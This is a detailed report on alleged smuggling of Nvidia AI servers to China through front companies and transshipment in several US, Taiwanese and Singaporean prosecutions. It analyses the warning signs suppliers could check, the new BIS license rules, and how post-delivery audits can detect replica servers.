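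| Jing "Harry" Chen, Tampa | Found customers in China | 4 |

Raymond faces two counts of violating the export control statute and one count of smuggling. Ho faces four and three, respectively, so prosecutors don't appear to hold Raymond responsible for every shipment. The group also bought from other suppliers, which the indictment neither names nor charges.

If the allegations are true, companies further up the supply chain had little chance of stopping the sales. Nvidia or a server maker could see that it was selling to a licensed distributor in Alabama. The distributor was responsible for checking who bought the chips next, and its owner was allegedly part of the scheme.

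Shortly after the arrests, Raymond was free on bond and the other three were in custody, according to *Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China*. A year later, on December 1, 2026, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* still described Janford's role as an allegation and reported no plea or verdict for any of the four. They remain presumed innocent.

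### ALX Solutions

ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, allegedly bought chips and exported them itself. In August 2025 prosecutors charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran the company, with illegally sending AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China. The chips included Nvidia's H100, according to the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*. Prosecutors brought the case by complaint, which rests on an agent's sworn statement and usually comes before an indictment.

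ALX was founded in 2022, shortly after the first controls (Freifeld 2025). According to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* (2025), it made at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Those companies never paid ALX for the goods. Companies in Hong Kong and China did, including one that paid $1 million in January 2024. Prosecutors also allege that ALX falsely labeled a December 2024 shipment containing chips that needed a license for export to China.

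Exports to Singapore and Malaysia did not require a license at that time, so the paperwork appeared valid when the goods left the United States, according to EconoTimes. To show that the exports were illegal, investigators had to connect them to China. When they searched ALX's office and seized the defendants' phones, they found messages about sending controlled chips through Malaysia to evade the rules.

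On January 16, 2026, a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in federal court in Los Angeles to conspiring to export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" to China (Clough, 2026, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*). In June, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for the same kind of conspiracy (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The place, goods and value match the ALX case, so the defendant in both reports is probably Geng or Yang. A guilty plea by one would not prove the case against the other.

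The sentence was short compared with the 20-year maximum for the export charge in the original complaint. The extra day helps the prisoner because federal inmates can earn time off for good conduct only on sentences longer than a year.

### What a supplier could have seen

In both cases, a supplier would have had only some of the evidence that looks damning when prosecutors lay it out together. The table separates what a supplier could have checked from what it could not have known.

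| Subject | Warning sign | Check that could reveal it | What only investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of business | A realtor was buying data center chips (Janford). | Ask what the company will use them for and who will run them. | That it had never completed a property deal |
| Age of company | It dated from just after the controls (ALX). | Look up the company in the state's business register. | Why its founders set it up |
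| Source of payment | Money came from China (both). | Compare the payer's name and country with the buyer's. | Payments from China into the buyer's own account |
| Data center | Neither company had an evident place to run the chips. | Ask which data center will host them, and contact its operator independently. | Where the chips were really going |
| Address | The office address was phony (Janford). | Look up the address, and visit it if the order is large. | Later shipments to companies in Southeast Asia |

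Janford's name was the easiest warning sign to notice. Gregory Kehoe, the US attorney whose office is prosecuting the case, asked, "What in heaven's name, is a realty company from Tampa doing" sending such chips to Malaysia and Thailand. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* also reported that Janford's office address was phony. A supplier could have asked why a realty company wanted hundreds of AI chips without knowing where they would be sent. It also didn't need to prove that Janford had sold no houses, because even an active realtor would have trouble explaining such an order.

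The electricity use would have been as hard to explain. An A100 uses between 250 and 400 watts at full load, depending on the version, so 400 of them need 100 to 160 kilowatts before cooling. That is about what 80 to 130 average American homes use, and far more than an ordinary office could supply. But Janford's group bought from several suppliers, so each supplier may have seen a much smaller order. A supplier could still have asked for the name of the data center and called its operator.

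The payments may have been the strongest sign, depending on how they reached the supplier. According to Maruccia, Raymond and other sellers received wire transfers that originated in China. If a Chinese company pays for a Tampa realtor's chips, the supplier's accounts department can see the payer's name on the bank record, and it needs to tell someone who knows what the order was for. But if the buyer pays from its own American account, the supplier sees nothing unusual, even if a Chinese company put the money there the day before. The buyer's bank is better able to notice that transfer.

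ALX's suppliers had fewer warning signs. A company's youth is only weak evidence of diversion, and a California reseller would not look odd to a supplier that often sold to resellers. The payments from Hong Kong and China went to ALX, not to its suppliers. A supplier could have asked who the end user was and contacted that company directly. If ALX had named one of the freight forwarders, the supplier would have had good reason to refuse the order.

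Suppliers can't look up their customers' earlier exports, because US law keeps export declarations confidential. Investigators could compare the recipients of ALX's 21 shipments with the companies that paid, but no supplier could have done that or read the defendants' messages. In the Janford case, according to SFist's *East Bay Man at Center of Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia Supercomputers* (2025), the authorities obtained texts in which Li said that Li's father had done similar business for the Chinese Communist Party. Such messages are strong evidence of what the defendants knew, but not of what an unwitting supplier should have noticed.

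Nationality would have been a poor guide in the Janford case, where two of the four people charged, including the only supplier, are US citizens. Refusing customers because of their ethnic background would turn away honest buyers and miss some dishonest ones, and it could violate civil rights law. A better approach is to ask every buyer the same questions and ask for more evidence as orders get larger. A laboratory that buys one server may only need to explain its project, while a new reseller that orders fifty should name the end user and the data center.

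Prosecutors allege in the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* that three people tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand. The company could not verify the end user, and the sale was never completed.

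## Checking a foreign buyer and the shipping route

The attempt to buy chips through Thailand failed because two American companies made their own checks. The law did not require a license to send AI servers to Thailand at the time, so no government official had to approve the buyer. Nor did it require one for Malaysia or Singapore until November 19, 2026, and prosecutors say smugglers used both countries.

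### Why a stopover was enough

Suppose that in 2024 a California reseller ordered 50 servers for a company in Kuala Lumpur. The supplier could check that Malaysia was not on the list of destinations that needed a license. It relied mostly on what the buyer said for everything else, including who owned the company and what it would do with the servers. Someone forging the papers therefore only had to name a plausible company in Malaysia.

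The servers could then go from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong. That leg was a reexport to China and needed a BIS license, but American customs officers don't inspect cargo leaving Malaysia. The stopover made the American paperwork look correct and left investigators to find evidence of the second leg abroad. The shipment was still unlawful, because a shipment meant for China from the start is an export to China. *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports that in the ALX case, the Justice Department described freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia as common transshipment points for hiding illegal shipments to China.

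### Earthmade Computer

On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. The indictment charges Lui with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) values the servers in the case at more than $300 million. Lui pleaded not guilty on October 5, and the judge set bail at about $1.5 million, according to the Chinese-language World Journal's *涉走私逾3億元AI產品去中國 華男不認罪 家屬痛哭*.

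Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others gave American manufacturers documents that named end users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Freight forwarders then allegedly sent the servers on to China. An FBI official said that Lui had sold them to the Chinese government.

One order shows how the scheme allegedly worked. In January 2024, Lui emailed a co-conspirator that a Malaysian transshipment company wanted 70 servers, according to STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026). The email included a form in which the Malaysian company acknowledged that it could not sell or forward the servers to restricted destinations. Later that month, Lui ordered 27 servers from an American manufacturer for about $7.6 million. They contained Nvidia H100s, and a packing list showed them traveling from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, according to the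 Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*. Two months after the order, a co-conspirator allegedly emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China.

The compliance form didn't keep the servers out of China, but it may help prosecutors. A conspirator who passed around a form explaining the restrictions would have trouble denying that they knew the conduct was unlawful.

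The payments were less revealing than those in the ALX case, where money from Hong Kong and China pointed to the real buyers. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reported that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies based in Malaysia between January and October 2024. The money came from the declared destination, so a bank that compared only countries would have found no mismatch. But a shipping company has little use for AI servers, and $176 million would buy more than 600 of them at $282,000 each.

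The manufacturer probably couldn't see those payments. Earthmade's age wouldn't have looked suspicious either, because Lui founded the company in 2021, before the controls existed. The manufacturer's best chance of detecting the diversion was to contact the end user named in the documents and ask where the servers would run. On the assumptions used for the 64-server order, 27 servers would need about 350 kilowatts, so a real customer should have been able to name a data center.

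### Two Thai companies and one buyer

Prosecutors say the buyer's papers in the Thai case were also false, but the suppliers found the problem before any servers left (Department of Justice, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring*).

In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, claiming to act for a Thai company, ordered 750 servers from a California hardware company for about $170 million. Six hundred of them contained a chip that could not be exported to China without a license. English signed a certification that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million toward the order.

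The hardware company then arranged a compliance review. English asked it to add two associates, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, to the emails. The company replied that Zheng's business was in China and that it was "odd" to have nobody from the Thai company on the thread. It also pointed out that US companies could not sell to end users headquartered in China. In February the chipmaker tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale collapsed.

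The signed certification and the $20 million payment were both consistent with a genuine customer. The email thread revealed that the buyer was not genuine, because a Thai company spending $170 million would normally send someone to discuss its own order. Asking about electricity would also have helped check the buyer's account. On the same assumptions as before, the 600 controlled servers would have needed nearly 8 megawatts, and few data centers in Thailand could have had that much to spare without the operator knowing.

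In April 2024 English tried again, ordering 500 servers from the same hardware company for a different Thai company. English signed another certificate, and that deal failed too. A search for the new company's name would not have revealed the connection to the earlier order, so a seller should record the people behind a failed order as well as the company.

Investigators later obtained text messages that no seller could have seen. In one, English wrote, "I fake these weeks ago," referring to the company details a seller would want. In another, Zheng told Kelly not to mention China in a message recruiting new partners. The government arrested Zheng in March 2026, and the other two surrendered. Prosecutors brought the case by criminal complaint, and the three are presumed innocent.

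### The inspection in Taiwan

Nvidia and Super Micro, a server maker, had stronger checks in Taiwan than American law required. Buyers had to be on Nvidia's list of approved customers, could not resell the servers, and had to document the end user and the intended use. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from both companies also had to inspect the site, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026).

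On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung charged nine people over an order for 130 servers that had passed all these checks. The servers contained Nvidia's B300 chips. The buyer, Flying Tiger Technology, claimed it would install them in a data center belonging to Chief Telecom, a Taiwanese company that rents out server space. Prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China.

The defendants allegedly knew that the data center lacked the electricity and network capacity for 130 servers. If each server draws about 14 kilowatts, and cooling and other equipment add 30%, the site would need about 2.4 megawatts. Prosecutors say the inspection was a sham. The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) reports that an Nvidia manager named Chang and a Super Micro employee took colleagues who did not know about the plan to the site, without telling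 them that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space. Chang then reported the inspection as complete, and Super Micro approved the sale.

The order also went through a distributor, Albatron, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. The defendants include Albatron's chief executive, a Chief Telecom project manager and the head of a customs clearance company. If the allegations are true, a supplier who called the data center to confirm the buyer's story could have reached someone involved in the scheme.

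In a better inspection, someone with no stake in the sale would have read the lease and the electricity contract. Sales staff can supply useful information about a customer, but they shouldn't certify their own orders.

The Associated Press's *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 50 servers went through Indonesia, 16 went directly to China, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong with the help of a Japanese company that some of the defendants had set up. Taiwanese customs officers stopped the last 56, which were declared for Japan, according to Stan's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (2026). Taipei Times (2026) reports only that the officers noticed "irregularities". Anyone who had both the customs declaration and the end-user documents could have seen a contradiction, because the end-user documents listed Taiwan as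 the servers' permanent location.

Resale was very profitable. The Next Web reports that a B300 server sells for around $1 million in China, nearly double the American price. Prosecutors say the head of Flying Tiger, who is still at large, received more than $21.2 million from the 74 servers, or about $286,000 per server.

Nvidia has not been accused of wrongdoing as a company, and Super Micro said its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of two of its former employees. BIS could still ask what the companies knew, since it warns exporters that one employee's knowledge can make a firm liable. Nvidia could argue that Chang was deceiving it and not acting on its behalf. Cadence could not make that argument, because the salespeople who hid their customer's identity were winning business for the company.

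### False papers as a local crime

The main charges in Keelung are forgery and breach of trust, which do not require Taiwan to enforce American export law. Prosecutors are seeking the five-year maximum for four of the defendants.

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Two were accused of promising a supplier that the servers would go only to authorized end users, and the third of naming a Singapore company as the end user. K. Shanmugam, then minister for home affairs and law, said the servers had gone on to Malaysia, and that the government did not know whether that was their final destination. In March 2025 prosecutors valued the transactions at about $390 million, and the court adjourned the case to August while the police continued their inquiries.

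Both prosecutions rest on statements that buyers made to suppliers. This gives suppliers another reason to collect a signed end-user certificate. If the supplier never asks who will use the servers, the buyer doesn't have to lie, and local prosecutors may have no crime to charge.

### Chinese-owned buyers outside China

None of the buyers in these cases presented itself as Chinese-owned. Many Chinese companies do openly own subsidiaries in Southeast Asia, and for a year some sellers were unsure whether sales to those subsidiaries needed a license.

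BIS had introduced the requirement in November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved the part covering the most powerful chips into its new worldwide license requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, sellers could reasonably wonder whether the older one still applied.

BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, published on May 31, 2026, that the older requirement still applied wherever the buyer itself was located. In June, BIS added that the guidance also covers servers and other products containing the chips.

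Some sellers may have made unlicensed sales during the year of confusion, and BIS directed readers to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure. Any such sales also created a problem for data centers, because General Prohibition Ten forbids using or servicing illegally exported chips. BIS said that genuine data center operators that otherwise follow the rules may keep using, storing, servicing and disposing of their chips until further notice. It did not offer this relief to the companies that sold the chips.

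The original requirement depended on the seller's knowledge. The guidance describes the later version without mentioning knowledge, so BIS might argue that even a seller who was deceived about the buyer's parent company is strictly liable. Crowell & Moring advises sellers to trace the ownership of all their customers, wherever those customers operate.

### Licenses for five countries

The headquarters rule doesn't help if the buyer hides its owner. The November 2026 rule addresses that by requiring a license for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the buyer claims to be. The requirement also covers transfers within each country.

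BIS reviews license applications case by case. According to National Law Review, the agency considers national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely its government cooperates with BIS. Most license exceptions are unavailable, although one for chip manufacturing remains.

A false buyer must now pass a review by BIS, which has access to intelligence and export records that a private seller lacks. BIS can also send someone to visit the buyer before deciding. A seller that ships to Kuala Lumpur without a license is now strictly liable, unless an exemption applies.

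The most important exemption covers shipments whose ultimate consignee (the party that receives the goods at their destination) or end user is headquartered in the US or has a US ultimate parent. The exporter must report these shipments to BIS each month, listing the parties' ultimate parents, any additional end users and the product's TPP.

### Which shipments the new rule would have caught

The table applies the November rule to the earlier cases, on the assumption that the allegations are true.

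| Case | Destination on the papers | License under the November rule? | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthmade | Malaysia, Singapore | Yes | The group could have applied with false documents, or claimed that the servers were for a US company. |
| ALX | Singapore, Malaysia | Yes | The same |
| Janford | Malaysia, Thailand | Yes, unless it claimed the exemption | Janford was a US company. |
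| Thai orders | Thailand | Yes | The sellers' own checks stopped both orders. |
| Singapore | Singapore | Yes | A false end user could appear in the application. |
| Keelung | Taiwan | No for the sale in Taiwan, yes for the 50 servers sent through Indonesia | The defendants were allegedly already ignoring the license requirement for China. |

The rule would have helped most in the Earthmade case. The manufacturer and the shipping company would have had a simple reason to stop 27 servers bound for Kuala Lumpur without a license, whatever they thought of the Malaysian buyer. To ship the servers anyway, the conspirators would have had to forge a license, deceive BIS or change their story.

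The license requirement for the five countries would have done little in the Keelung case, because Taiwan is not one of them and the sale that put the servers in Flying Tiger's hands would still not have needed a license. The Indonesian leg would now be a separate violation, but people who were sending servers directly to China were unlikely to apply for a license to Indonesia. In the separate Super Micro case in New York, Kovar reports, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion in servers went through Taiwan to another company that repackaged them for China.

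### Could an American front company use the exemption?

According to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*, the alleged Janford conspiracy lasted from September 2023 to November 2025, so it ended a year before the exemption existed. If the new rule had applied, the Tampa company would have appeared to qualify by naming itself as the consignee of servers going to Malaysia.

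The company would not have been entitled to ship the servers, because they were allegedly for China, and exports to China need a license regardless of who sends them. The exemption removes only the new license requirement for the five countries. But the freight forwarder and the customs officer would have seen an American company sending equipment to itself, with a legal reason for having no license.

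The monthly reports make this riskier for the front company. A realtor reporting hundreds of A100s in Malaysia would look odd, and BIS could compare the reports with other records. A false report would also give prosecutors another charge. However, the front company would write the report itself and could move the servers before the report was due. A report on servers shipped on December 1, 2026, isn't due until January 4, 2027, which leaves more than a month to move them.

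BIS could reduce this risk by requiring the report before shipment, though that would somewhat burden large American cloud companies that ship constantly. It could also limit the exemption to companies that already run data centers. Until then, sellers should treat a buyer's US headquarters as one fact to verify. They should ask an American buyer whose servers are going to Malaysia for the same evidence they would ask of a Malaysian buyer, including the name of a data center that can confirm the lease.

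### Will the trade move elsewhere?

If a B300 server sells in China for almost $500,000 more than it costs in the United States, smugglers have good reason to pay for an extra flight and another shell company to use a different route. The Keelung defendants had allegedly already used Japan, which is not among the five countries, and needed only a newly formed company there.

The rule allows BIS to add countries, but BIS has to notice a new route before it can act, and by then some chips will have gone through. Requiring licenses everywhere, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done, would avoid that delay, but BIS would then have to examine a great many honest sales.

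Some countries would be harder to divert chips through than Malaysia was. Taiwan's customs officers stopped 56 servers, and other countries with capable customs services might do the same. The Next Web reports, however, that advanced AI chips are not on the EU's list of controlled goods, because Russia blocked agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the international group whose decisions the EU uses for much of its list. A reexport from Europe that breaks American law might therefore not break EU export rules, although some member states have their own controls.

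A list of five countries is a poor guide to risk for sellers. A new reseller in Japan with no evident customers deserves at least as many questions as an established data center operator in Malaysia, even though only the sale to Malaysia needs a license.

### Objections from the exporting countries and the industry

Even before the November rule, Southeast Asian governments had reasons to dispute their countries' reputation as smuggling routes. Singapore looked like one of Nvidia's largest markets because many companies pay their bills there. In February 2025 Tan See Leng, then a trade minister, told parliament that goods physically delivered to Singapore accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. The sales figures are therefore poor evidence of diversion, but the servers in the fraud case did pass through Singapore.

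Malaysia introduced its own permit requirement for exporting or transshipping American AI chips in July 2025. If its officials enforce that rule well, BIS's review criteria should favor Malaysian buyers. An honest company still can't control how BIS judges its government, and may lose an order to a competitor in a country that isn't on the list.

The exemption adds to this disadvantage because an American cloud company can equip a data center in Malaysia by filing a report, while a Malaysian rival must wait for a license to buy the same servers. Defenders of the exemption usually argue that US authorities can investigate and punish American companies more easily, which is true of Microsoft but much less true of a company like Janford.

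Nvidia argued in January 2025 that the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing would harm American competitiveness, and the Los Angeles Times reports that it and AMD still lobby against restrictions. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. Two months later, according to Taiwanese prosecutors, the Keelung defendants made their plan to export the B300 servers. The Next Web reports that by the time of the charges, Nvidia had removed more than half of its Asian customers from its approved list. This went further than BIS's rule in countries such as Taiwan, where no license is necessary.

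The objection about cost is stronger, because a license delays a sale and servers lose value as newer chips come out. BIS is still taking comments on the rule, and companies could tell it how long their applications take and how many legitimate orders they lose. Those figures would help BIS decide whether to add countries, narrow the exemption, or offer faster licensing to reliable buyers in the five countries.

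## Checking after delivery that the servers are still there

Before a sale, a seller or BIS can only judge what the buyer says it will do. The inspection in the Keelung case took place before delivery, and Taiwanese prosecutors say 74 of the servers went to China afterwards. To find out whether a buyer has kept its promise, someone has to inspect the servers again after they arrive.

The EAR don't generally require sellers to check that servers are still where they were delivered, although BIS can make such checks a condition of a license. A seller still has good reason to check, because a customer that bought servers this year will probably want more next year, and the location of the first batch is the best evidence of where the second will end up. Super Micro audited one such customer in August 2025, and prosecutors say its auditors counted replica servers.

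### What the check has to establish

A post-delivery check has to establish that the machines exist, that they are the ones the seller delivered, that they are running, and that they belong to the company named in the sale. One piece of evidence rarely establishes all four. A photograph of full racks suggests that the machines exist, but they may have come from another supplier. Matching serial numbers identify the machines, but if they are switched off, the buyer may be about to move them. Servers running in the right building may belong to a tenant unknown to the seller.

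| Method | What it can show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Site audit | Machines of the right kind are at the stated address. | The buyer knows the date and decides what the visitor sees. |
| Serial-number count | These are the machines the seller delivered. | A printed label can end up on a different machine. |
| Electricity records | Equipment of about the right size is running. | A bill for the whole building doesn't identify the equipment. |
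| Network records | The servers exchange data with each other and with users. | Other computers produce traffic too, and the operator may withhold records to protect its customers. |
| Software reports from the machines | Particular chips are switched on and working. | The owner can block the reports, and an internet address is weak evidence of location. |
| Leases and contracts | The stated user has a right to the space and the machines. | The buyer can forge them. |
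| BIS end-use check | Officers can ask for all of the above. | BIS can visit only some buyers, and advance notice gives them time to prepare. |

Suppliers can get some evidence without an audit, because working servers download updates and need spare parts. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, unexpected faults, mostly in the hardware, interrupted training 419 times in 54 days. If a customer with that many chips hasn't asked for any parts in a year, the servers are probably switched off or somebody else is repairing them. Requests for parts tend to stop when servers are diverted. *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Nvidia provides no service or support for diverted servers.

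BIS calls its own visit after delivery a post-shipment verification. Its officers normally need the host government's cooperation. In June 2025, for example, BIS agents and Singapore law enforcement officials checked the Singapore company Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. If BIS can't confirm that a buyer is genuine, it can put the buyer on its Unverified List, and suppliers then can't use license exceptions for that buyer.

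### The Super Micro indictment

On March 19, 2026, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Super Micro (also written Supermicro). Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company in 1993 and was a board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office. He is not the Nvidia manager named Chang in the Keelung case. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

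The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The servers contained Nvidia's B200, H100 and H200 chips, and nobody had a license to send them to China.

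Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Bloomberg identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, and named Alibaba as one of the final customers, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. Alibaba denied having business ties with OBON or Super Micro and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers.

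Company-1 grew into one of Super Micro's 15 largest customers, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*. Super Micro's compliance team noticed the growth, put shipments on hold and started audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, the defendants Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to have the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, helped Company-1's executives manage access during audits, and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data center space.

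The compliance team was evidently right to worry about whether the buyer had a suitable data center, because the lack of one was also the weak point in the Keelung case. But a lease supplied by the buyer isn't enough to show that it has one unless the landlord confirms the lease.

### The same replicas, twice

In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at Company-1's storage sites, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that the auditors saw non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. A team in Southeast Asia had set up thousands of these "dummy" servers, according to Fortune (2026).

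The indictment, as quoted by the television station KEYT, alleges that one of the auditors was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1 while Sun supplied photos and videos of the staged servers. EconoTimes adds that the auditor was staying with a buyer. If the allegations are true, the audit report relied partly on pictures from a man who was helping to hide the diversion.

Some of the same replicas allegedly reappeared in December, when the Commerce Department was due to inspect Company-1's purchases. On December 18, the day before the inspection, surveillance cameras allegedly filmed Sun and others loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting the stickers on the replicas, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors say that during the inspection Sun posed as an assistant at a law firm representing the buyer, answered questions, and made false statements to a Commerce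 officer.

Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection and don't say that it succeeded. Super Micro's chief executive went further in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (2026), describing schemes that "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team".

### Guilty plea and denials

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate the export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The March announcement had listed only the first three. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to November 12 and reports that Sun must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. His sentencing is set for September 8, 2027.

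The plea is strong evidence of a conspiracy, but it doesn't prove what Liaw or Chang did. Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, as Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported. If Sun testifies against him, defense lawyers can point out that Sun hopes for a shorter sentence. The court postponed Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, and EconoTimes now gives his court date as May 3, 2027. Chang remains at large, and both defendants are presumed innocent.

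Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. Prosecutors have sent Nvidia subpoenas about the diverted servers, but they regard it as a witness, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*. Super Micro said in March that the alleged conduct broke its policies, and it has cut ties with all three people.

In August, Supermicro (2026) announced the results of an investigation by its independent directors. They found no evidence that any *current* member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme, a finding that excludes Liaw, who had resigned. They also found that the company hadn't *directly* sold controlled products to *known* restricted parties, which would be consistent with a sale through a front company. They concluded that the compliance staff had acted in good faith, but the company dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business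 development for breaking its policies.

Other inquiries continue. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reported that Super Micro had received subpoenas from a federal grand jury and the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*, Singapore's home affairs ministry complained in November 2026 that the company had given only limited cooperation to a separate investigation there. Super Micro replied that it had been responsive.

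### What a replica can't do

The buyer's story was apparently that the servers were in storage. That would explain why they weren't running, but it should have worried the auditors. At the $300,000 per server assumed earlier, 2,107 servers would have cost about $630 million. If they lose their value evenly over five years, the buyer loses more than $10 million for each month they sit in a warehouse. An honest buyer might store some servers while it waits for a building to open, but it could name the building and the opening date.

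The buyer would have had difficulty getting around a request to move the servers to a data center and switch them on. On the assumptions used for the 64-server order, 2,107 servers at full load need about 27 megawatts, roughly as much as 22,000 American homes. The electricity would cost about $2 million a month at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The auditor can get the bills from the utility or the data center operator instead of from the buyer.

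Even in a warehouse, an auditor with a power supply can test individual machines. The most reliable test uses a feature that Nvidia built into the H100 and its successors so that customers could confirm they were using a genuine chip. Each chip contains a secret key from the factory, and the test works like this:

1. The auditor picks a server and disconnects it from every outside network, so that a real server elsewhere can't answer for it.
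2. From the auditor's own laptop, the auditor sends each chip a new random number.
3. The chip uses its secret key to sign the number, without revealing the key.
4. The auditor checks the signature against Nvidia's certificate for that chip, then compares the chip's identity with the supplier's delivery records.
5. The auditor runs a short calculation and measures its speed and the electricity the server uses.

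A replica would fail at the third step, whatever label was on the box. A server containing older chips might run and use plenty of electricity, but its chips would have the wrong identities and be too slow. Some servers need reconfiguring before they can do the signing test. Starting a machine and reading the serial numbers stored in its electronics would have been enough to expose the alleged replicas, because changing the labels with a hair dryer doesn't change those stored numbers.

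The auditor can test a sample of the servers instead of all of them. If every server is a replica, testing one is enough, as long as the auditor chooses which one. If the buyer has replaced a tenth of 2,107 servers, testing 30 at random will find at least one replica 96% of the time. If the buyer has replaced only 2%, the missing servers would still be worth more than $12 million. The chance of finding a replica by testing 30 would then fall to 46%, and the auditor would need to test about 145 to raise it to 95%.

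The auditor also has to know how many servers to expect. At $300,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 servers, four times as many as the team counted in August. Some of the rest may have been at other sites, or Company-1 may have bought them later. But an audit that checks only the servers on the buyer's list will miss any the buyer left off, so the list should come from the seller's shipping records.

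Each of these tests shows only where the servers are on the day it is done. The buyer can move them the following week, and a Chinese company may be using them over the internet even if they never move.

### Who controls the audit

Super Micro's own staff carried out the August audit, but if the allegations are true, the buyer's side controlled it, because Chang helped decide who would inspect and what they could see, and Sun supplied the pictures. An audit can therefore look independent even if the buyer arranged it.

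Megaspeed, which is under criminal investigation in the United States, said on November 12, 2026 that it had hired an American law firm to count its chips and assess its compliance. It did not say how many chips it owned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The lawyers may do the work honestly, but Megaspeed can decide how much of the result to disclose.

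An independent auditor would choose the date, give little notice and pick the machines. They would take the readings personally, send them straight to the seller's compliance staff, and accept no travel, lodging or entertainment from the buyer. The auditor would also need to be independent of the seller's sales department, because both Liaw and Chang had reasons to want the sales to continue and could evidently interfere with the compliance team's holds. If a board member may be involved, the results should also go to directors who don't work in the business.

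What an independent audit finds depends on its scope. In 2024 a director reviewed 11 of Super Micro's export transactions and found weaknesses in documentation and tracking but no evidence that anyone had tried to evade the controls, although prosecutors say the scheme was already under way. According to the National Law Review, the director looked mainly at shipments that might have involved Russia.

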